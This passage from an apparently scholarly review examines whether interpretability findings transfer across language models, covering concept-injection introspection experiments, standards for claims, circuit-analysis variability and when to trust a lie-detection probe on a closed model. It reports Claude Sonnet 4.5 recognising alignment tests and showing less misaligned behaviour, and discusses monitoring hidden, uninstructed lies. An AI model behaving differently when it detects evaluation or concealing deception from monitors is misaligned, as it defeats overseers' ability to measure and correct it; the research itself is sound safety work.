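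Manek also proposes that the best layer moves from late to early as models get larger. This trend fits five of the six Qwen models, but the smallest has its best layer a third of the way through. It also fits the three Gemma models, although the best layer moved slightly later from 2 to 9 billion weights. It does not fit Llama, which Manek treats as a contrast family. That is more defensible than leaving Llama out, since he reports its results and notes that two similar sizes are too few to show a trend. But he formed the claim from these 11 models, so it needs testing on others.

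### Injected concepts in Claude

The dispute over introspection began with a finding about Claude models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether these models could report a change he made to their activations. For each of 50 random words, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [word]", then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for the concept. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

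An answer counted as a success only if it met four criteria:

- The model said that it detected an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It reported the detection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.
- The answer was coherent.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. Seven other released Claude models succeeded less often. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

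The 20 per cent figure is uncertain. If Lindsey ran one trial per word at each setting, it comes from about ten successes in 50, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 34 per cent. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to overstate the rate. A replication should therefore be able to detect a rate well below 20 per cent.

A failure in another company's model can count against a wider claim, such as that large chat models in general have this ability, but it cannot refute the claim that some Claude models have it.

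### No successes in 400 trials on Llama

In 2026, an independent researcher tried the experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model, and judged the results by Lindsey's four criteria. The main run covered two concepts ("love" and text in capital letters), five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination. None of the 400 trials succeeded, and there were no false positives in 80 trials without an injection. The answers were coherent at low strengths but did not mention the concept, and those that mentioned it at high strengths were garbled.

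The earlier calculation for an unbroken run of successes also applies to failures. If the true success rate at one combination is r, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − r)²⁰.

| True success rate | Probability of no successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |

By the usual 5 per cent standard, 20 trials can therefore exclude rates above about 14 per cent. They can exclude Claude's rate of 20 per cent at that combination, but not a rate of 10 per cent.

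Pooling all 400 trials would lower the limit to 0.7 per cent, but only if the rate was the same at every combination. Lindsey's results suggest that it wasn't, since success in Claude depended strongly on layer and strength. If only one of the five strengths was suitable, only 80 trials are relevant and the limit is 3.7 per cent. If only one of the two concepts was suitable as well, only 40 trials are relevant and the limit is 7 per cent.

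Repeated trials also cannot make up for testing only two concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and measured how often the model reported an injection, whether or not it named the right concept. For 258 of the concepts, the rate was below 32 per cent and averaged about 9 per cent. For the other 242, it averaged about 66 per cent. Two concepts drawn at random would both come from the low group about 27 per cent of the time. If Llama's rates vary as much, an estimate for the model based on two concepts could easily be too low.

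To fit the model on rented hardware, the researcher also stored its weights with 8 bits per number instead of 16. The rounding might disturb whatever Llama would use to detect an injection. The researcher could check this simply by running a smaller Llama model at both precisions and comparing the results.

### The same Llama model at other layers

The most useful comparison is *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts, eight layers and a range of injection strengths. At layer 30 of 126, the model reported an injection in 31.7 per cent of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9 per cent. It gave no false positives in 50 trials without an injection.

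At later layers, the effect nearly disappeared. Detection was only 4.3 per cent at layer 70, and the right concept appeared in only 0.7 per cent of coherent answers at layer 80. The unsuccessful attempt used layer 84 in its main run and layers 70, 90 and 100 in a further search. The researcher chose layer 84 because it is about two thirds of the way through the model, where injection worked best in Claude. In Llama, the best layer Lederman and Mahowald tried was about a quarter of the way through.

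The two results are therefore compatible. If the success rate at layer 84 were 0.7 per cent, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6 per cent of the time. The true rate under Lindsey's criteria is probably lower, because Lederman and Mahowald accepted related words as correct, did not require the model to report the injection before naming the concept, and ignored incoherent answers. For the same reasons, their 12.9 per cent is not directly comparable with Claude's 20 per cent.

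The best explanation for the zero result is that the test failed to transfer. The evidence suggests that it used the wrong layer, and its low power to detect small effects made the problem worse. Reduced precision isn't needed to explain the result. Llama might still rarely meet all four criteria, even at layer 30. Testing this would require Lindsey's grading, many concepts and a search over earlier layers.

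### Results in other open-weight models

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt can matter as much as the layer. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. They then measured the probability of the answer "yes" rather than sampling answers. With a plain prompt, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document arguing that language models can introspect, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

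The same document had the opposite effect in Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75 to 38 per cent, mainly because the model nearly always answered "yes".

Two teams reached opposite conclusions about the same model, Qwen2.5-72B. According to Singh and colleagues, it almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that its accuracy was only 55 per cent with a plain prompt, where chance is 50 per cent, but 89 per cent with the document about introspection. An unrelated document of similar length also helped, so the content of the document was not the only reason for the improvement. A team that used only the plain prompt could have wrongly counted this model as a counterexample.

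| Model | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | Reported injections in 32% of coherent answers at the best layer |
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | Reported injections in 54% of coherent answers at the best layer |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | Reported about 39% of injections, with no false positives |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Macar and colleagues | Reported injections more often than false positives only after preference training |
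| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Almost no effect with a plain prompt, a large one with the document |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Worked with a plain prompt, failed with the document |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Near chance with a plain prompt, 89% accuracy with the document |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B | Singh and colleagues | Reported injections, with very few false positives |

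These results cover the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo model families, from four developers, so detecting an injection is not unique to Claude. The percentages can't be ranked because the studies used different prompts, concepts and rules for counting answers. The studies are also not fully independent, since Lindsey is one of Macar's co-authors.

### What the successful replications confirm

Successful replications also need interpretation, because they may confirm a weaker property than the original claim. Lindsey's criteria require a model both to detect an injection and to name the injected concept, but models seem able to do the first without the second. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen3 235B (75 per cent of its wrong guesses) and Llama 3.1 405B (21 per cent). Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying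 what it is. On this view, they often name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to mention it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but for injections in later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.

Some of the detection may come from a tendency to say "yes" to such questions. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen while asking whether it could feel that it had hands, and at one setting it said yes 29 per cent of the time. At many layers, it also reported an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as often as in itself. At the layers they consider most reliable, Qwen reported injections in itself more often than it made any of these false claims. They had earlier argued that the gap between reports about itself and about another model was evidence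 that the model has direct access to its own states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that longer prompts about the model itself also reduced the reports.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect a change to their activations or just anything unusual. In some trials, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections too. When the team added a third answer option, for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably tell these trials from injections. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, failed in the same way.

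The evidence from open-weight models therefore supports the claim that several chat models report something unusual more often when researchers change their activations. It does not yet support the stronger claim that these models monitor their own internal states. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so whether those models would pass is unknown.

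### Which narrower claim to test

The researcher who found no successes in Llama tentatively concluded that introspection, as Lindsey measures it, comes from Anthropic's post-training. This conclusion is premature, because the choice of layer explains the failure more simply. It might still hold for Lindsey's full set of criteria, since no open-weight study has matched Claude's result under the same conditions. But Lindsey wrote that he could not tell whether differences between Claude models came from pretraining, post-training or both.

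Macar and colleagues give better grounds for a different condition. They tested OLMo 3.1 32B at each published stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo claimed to detect injections more often when there was none. The ability appeared only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. They then repeated this step themselves, starting from the fine-tuned model:

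| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs as intended | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| Preferred answers only, by imitation | −13.5 |
| Preference pairs with reversed labels | −21.8 |

Applying preference training to the base version of Gemma 3 27B also produced the ability. Researchers can check a model's training history without running the introspection test, so the condition is more than a label for the models that passed. The narrower claim can also be tested. If it is right, a model trained only by imitation should not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. A preference-trained model that still fails after a search over layers, strengths, prompts and many concepts would be an exception.

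## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, including for models that cannot be opened

Macar and colleagues found that preference training gave two models the ability to detect injected concepts. Anyone who wants to publish this as a general finding, or rely on it when judging an untested model, has to decide whether two models are enough. Researchers have proposed several standards for such decisions, but most cover how to state and test a claim and don't specify how many models are needed.

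### Standards for stating and testing a claim

Joshi and colleagues, who audited the wording of 186 claims, also wrote a seven-item checklist for authors. For the refusal claim used as an example earlier, a completed checklist might look like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What the study measures | Change in the share of harmful requests refused after ablating a direction |
| Rung of the method | Intervention |
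| Rung of the claim | Intervention |
| Is the method's rung at least as high as the claim's? | Yes |
| Alternatives not ruled out | The direction may also carry the tone of the request; other directions may work as well |
| What the team varied to test robustness | Prompt wording; random directions of equal size |
| Where the finding applies, and no further | Six named chat models, English prompts |

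The fifth item concerns what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. How far researchers must narrow the class depends on their purpose. They can sort activations into two groups even if the representation's coordinates are mixed together, but to edit one piece of knowledge they need to know the individual coordinates.

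The last item records which models a study covered, but the checklist doesn't help extend the claim to other models. A team that tested six models and limited its claim to "these six models" would pass, but an auditor with a seventh model would learn nothing about that model.

The typology of models that Trott asks for would help this auditor predict which pairs share mechanisms and on which of his five axes. In a very small example from his own data, attention to the previous token rose in more similar ways among larger Pythia models than among smaller ones. A full typology would let people predict such similarities before anyone had opened the second model. Existing family trees don't, because they group models by their outputs or weights, and close relatives may still differ in a particular circuit.

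One objection is that developers release too few random seeds and training checkpoints for anyone to build such a typology. Trott accepts this and thinks solving it will probably take coordination between institutions. For now, the typology is a goal for the field and cannot settle a dispute about a particular finding.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a claim. It must be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on changed inputs. It must also be predictive, meaning it implies in advance what the model will do under stated conditions.

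They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that one neuron controls the choice, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men. Both explanations fit the data, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would show which is right.

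Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods and found none that clearly met all three requirements. Attention maps failed all three, sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility, and probes passed only on reproducibility. Even that pass seems generous, because the lie probes discussed earlier did much worse on new types of lie. The requirements also don't include testing other models, so a circuit could satisfy all three in GPT-2 small and exist nowhere else.

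*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) has a similar checklist for methods that explain a model to its users. The checklist requires a precise definition, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users. The team had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three large machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The team checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

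They consider the objection that methods came before theory in deep learning too. They reply that deep learning's predictions kept getting more accurate, which was a clear sign of progress, and that explanation methods have no such sign. Their criticism applies more to an auditor's probe than to a paper about induction heads, because it is not aimed at research that studies model internals to advance science.

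### What conferences ask for

Reviewers often decide whether a paper has tested enough models. NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* for 2026 tells authors that claims should match results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize". The wording gives no number of models, so reviewers have to judge each case. NeurIPS's *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) list negative results as a contribution type that authors can choose. This gives failed replications a place in the literature, which may help because readers see mostly successes.

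ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for several conferences on language technology, advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other venue with a policy on studying closed models. They consider it a valid reason for rejection if a paper draws conclusions from closed models without dealing with the problems this causes. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review has also let authors report common faults in reviews, such as calling work "not novel" without citing earlier work.

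A reviewer who asks only for "more models" may get three more sizes of Qwen, so it is better to name the competing explanation that testing a new model should rule out. If no suitable model is available or affordable, the researchers can narrow the claim without running more experiments.

### Whether success on a task is enough

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose a different test. Their team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for the real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers believe they had come closer to that goal.

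Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction only had to work in this one model, so it didn't matter whether evaluation awareness grows with size in other model families, which is still disputed.

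Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointing experience. They spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but they say they learned far more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built from an autoencoder's features would hold up better on new kinds of data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly want to judge interpretability by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside the field.

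Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic test relies on an assumption it was meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task is good evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. They see the failure of the autoencoder probes as an example, because the training data had not determined which features would still work elsewhere.

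Gao (2025), an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that if nobody knows why a method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. This matters for untested models because Gao expects future systems to look very different from today's. Gao compares relying on such a method to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs. A researcher who understands the mechanism has a better idea of which changes would break the method.

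One reader of Gao's post replied that full understanding is out of reach because networks contain too much detail and their components compensate for one another, but agreed that many of the ambitious projects are more likely to carry over to very different systems. Gao concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest available tests of an explanation, so the understanding that would justify confidence about future models does not exist yet.

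The pragmatic test seems right for a laboratory that can check each new model before relying on a method. It is less useful to someone who cannot run that check but still needs a reason to expect the next model to be similar.

### When the verdict changes within one model

All these standards assume that researchers know what they found in the models they tested. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) checked this assumption for circuits. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation on how their systems work, and the paper examined whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

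The model was GPT-2 small. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including the method for finding the circuit, the way of ablating components and the metric. Every option came from a published implementation. The procedure had four steps:

1. Software searched for a circuit under each combination of search settings. This gave 1,320 completed runs, after one of the seven search methods crashed every time.
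2. Mahale scored each run with four metrics and three size thresholds, for a total of 15,840 analyses.
3. In 52 per cent of the analyses, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced one.
4. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, drawn at random, give different statements:

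F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over the statements

where n is the number of analyses that gave a particular statement and N is the total. F was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, came from 41 per cent of analyses. The second most common attributed it to a few components in late layers.

The choice of metric had the most influence, but the flip rate was still 59.4 per cent when the metric was held fixed. It was 27.1 per cent when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers were responsible. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped to predict which ones another would get right.

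Two real teams might agree more often than the 73 per cent figure implies, because both might choose the popular settings. The figure gives every surviving analysis equal weight, but 52 per cent of them used the same metric, since most circuits failed on the other three. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for random ones, so the circuits were not just noise. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m.

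If the result holds up, testing more models cannot make an unstable finding reliable. Suppose two teams study identical copies of GPT-2 small, and each picks its settings at random from Mahale's analyses. They would report different statements roughly 73 per cent of the time. Different findings from two models would therefore be weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

Using the same analysis on every model would restore agreement, but that agreement could reflect a bias in the analysis. If the analysis tends to favour early layers, for example, it may find an early circuit in every model. Researchers first need to know how much the result for a single model varies with the choice of analysis. They can then run the same range of analyses on each new model and compare the results.

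Mahale proposes that the analyst list the defensible settings in advance, run them all, and file a statement only if a large enough share agree. The most lenient version of this rule requires 80 per cent agreement, about twice what the most common statement reached. The rule does not require a regulator to decide which setting is correct, but an analyst could raise the share by leaving settings that disagree off the list.

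### Extrapolating with partial knowledge of the target

Biologists face a similar problem when they use animals to predict effects in humans. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the animal. They then identify the steps at which humans are likely to differ in a way that matters, and compare the two species only at those steps. Late steps are especially useful to compare, because an earlier difference that affects the outcome should also show up there.

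One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Both species convert it into a compound that damages DNA, but mice dispose of that compound much more effectively. To decide which species is the better guide for humans, researchers can concentrate on the disposal step and the damage that follows, where humans are more like rats.

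Steel's method faces a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide to humans, researchers have to know something about the mechanism in humans. But if they knew enough about it to be certain, they would already know what the poison does to people and would not need the rats. Steel answers that partial knowledge is enough. Researchers can compare a few steps of the mechanism in rats and humans without learning the whole mechanism in humans.

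Checking a finding directly in a new model works fairly well when the model's weights are open. Suppose a lie probe works in six models, and a team wants to use it in a seventh. The models are likely to differ in which layer carries the information and in whether the probe's direction responds to falsehood or merely to wording such as "I do not know". The team can check both with a modest set of examples, without repeating the original study.

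Outsiders cannot make even this comparison for a closed model. They can observe its behaviour, which is the last step, but this does not help because two models can produce the same lie by different internal routes. Similarity at a late step is useful to a toxicologist, who cares about the outcome, but a probe reads an intermediate step, about which the outcome provides little information.

The developer of the closed model can read its activations, but comparing it with the old models requires activations for statements known to be lies and for honest ones. With those, the developer can measure directly how well the probe works and has little need to infer it from the comparison. The six open models are still useful, because they suggest which layers and training examples to try first and give a reason to think the effort worthwhile.

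Researchers cannot examine a future model, but they can often guess how it will differ from present ones and test the finding on current models that already have the expected change. For the Assistant Axis, that could mean testing a reasoning model with a mixture-of-experts architecture instead of another dense model. This approach only covers changes that somebody has anticipated.

### What outsiders cannot check, and what laboratories could publish

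Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems with drawing conclusions from closed models. The first is that providers update their products, sometimes without announcing it, and withdraw old models. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose accuracy at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. A finding about a model's internals can also become outdated in this way, and outsiders may not notice.

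They call the second problem credit assignment. A chat product may contain hidden instructions, filters, web search and more than one model. If it declines a request, an outsider cannot tell whether the language model refused or a separate filter blocked it, so a test of refusals through the chat window may not test the model at all.

The third problem is restricted information. Closed products return text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but no activations. By this analysis, outsiders can use a closed model to prove that some system can do something, but not for mechanistic work. Open weights are not always enough, since a question about the effects of training may also require the training data.

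Providers could solve part of this problem by letting researchers choose an exact model version, keeping old versions available, and giving credible assurances that they have done so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that currently offers these guarantees. Providers could also host the language model without the surrounding product and publish full output probabilities.

None of this would let outsiders validate a probe, but the laboratory could run the test itself and publish a report that contains:

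- the exact version tested, and whether it is the version that customers use;
- the number and type of lies and honest answers, and how the laboratory obtained them;
- the share of lies caught and of honest answers wrongly flagged, at a threshold fixed in advance;
- the same figures for random directions;
- every layer and setting tried, with the share that gave the same verdict.

A report like this still relies on trust, because the laboratory has an interest in the result. An independent group could reduce this problem by writing the test questions and keeping them secret until the laboratory has finalized its probe. A laboratory could also let outsiders submit a probe and receive only its scores. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States already gives researchers free remote access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models it hosts. Laboratories would probably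 limit the number of queries to a closed model, because they might worry that repeated queries would reveal something about its weights.

### A probe for a seventh, closed model

Suppose a lie probe has worked in six open-weight models from unrelated families, and the developer of a closed model is considering using one. The developer can follow the published procedure and trust the resulting probe, test the probe on the closed model first, or decide not to use one.

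Let q be the probability that the probe works in the closed model. Let L be the cost of trusting a faulty probe, M the cost of giving up a working one, and T the cost of the test. The test passes a share s of working probes and a share f of faulty ones. The expected costs are

trust: (1 − q)L

test first: T + q(1 − s)M + (1 − q)fL

do without: qM

After six successes in six models, Laplace's rule gives a q of 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. This assumes the closed model is another random draw from the same population, which is doubtful, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a lower figure, such as 60 per cent. Suppose the test costs 1 unit and passes 90 per cent of working probes and 5 per cent of faulty ones.

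The decision depends on the stakes, as two examples with invented numbers show. If staff use the probe to choose which conversations to read first, a faulty probe wastes some of their time (L = 5), and losing a working one is a minor inconvenience (M = 2). If the developer plans to remove another safeguard because the probe is in place, a faulty probe could let serious deception go unnoticed (L = 1,000), while giving up a working one means continuing to pay for the other safeguard (M = 50).

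| Use | Probability that the probe works | Trust | Test first | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to read | 87.5% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Choosing what to read | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Replacing a safeguard | 87.5% | 125 | 12 | 44 |
| Replacing a safeguard | 60% | 400 | 24 | 30 |

Six open models may be enough for choosing what to read, depending on how similar the developer thinks the closed model is to them. For replacing a safeguard, testing the probe is cheapest at either probability. By Laplace's rule, the probe would have to succeed in 158 other independent models in a row before trusting it became cheaper than testing it once.

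People who read the same paper can therefore reasonably reach different decisions. Authors cannot know what a wrong decision would mean for every reader, so they help readers more by reporting how many independent models they tested, how they chose them and which ones the finding did not hold in than by declaring that it "generalises".

The test on the closed model can be small. The claim now concerns one model, so the sample is a set of statements, and the formula for unbroken runs applies to them. If the probe catches all of 29 independently chosen lies, the lower bound on its detection rate for lies of that kind is 90 per cent. If it flags none of 299 honest answers, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. The developer has to choose the layer and threshold on other examples, or both figures will be too optimistic.

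The test should include lies that a model tells for its own reasons and tries to hide, because the safeguard is meant to catch these. They are much harder to collect than lies a developer produces by telling a model to lie, or by pressuring it to contradict something it has shown it knows. If the test contains only lies told on instruction, it may pass many probes that would miss the uninstructed ones. Suppose it passes half of all faulty probes instead of 5 per cent. With q at 87.5 per cent, the expected cost of testing first and then replacing the safeguard rises from 12 to 68. Keeping the old safeguard and doing without the probe has an expected cost of 44, so the developer should do that even if the probe has passed its test in all seven models.
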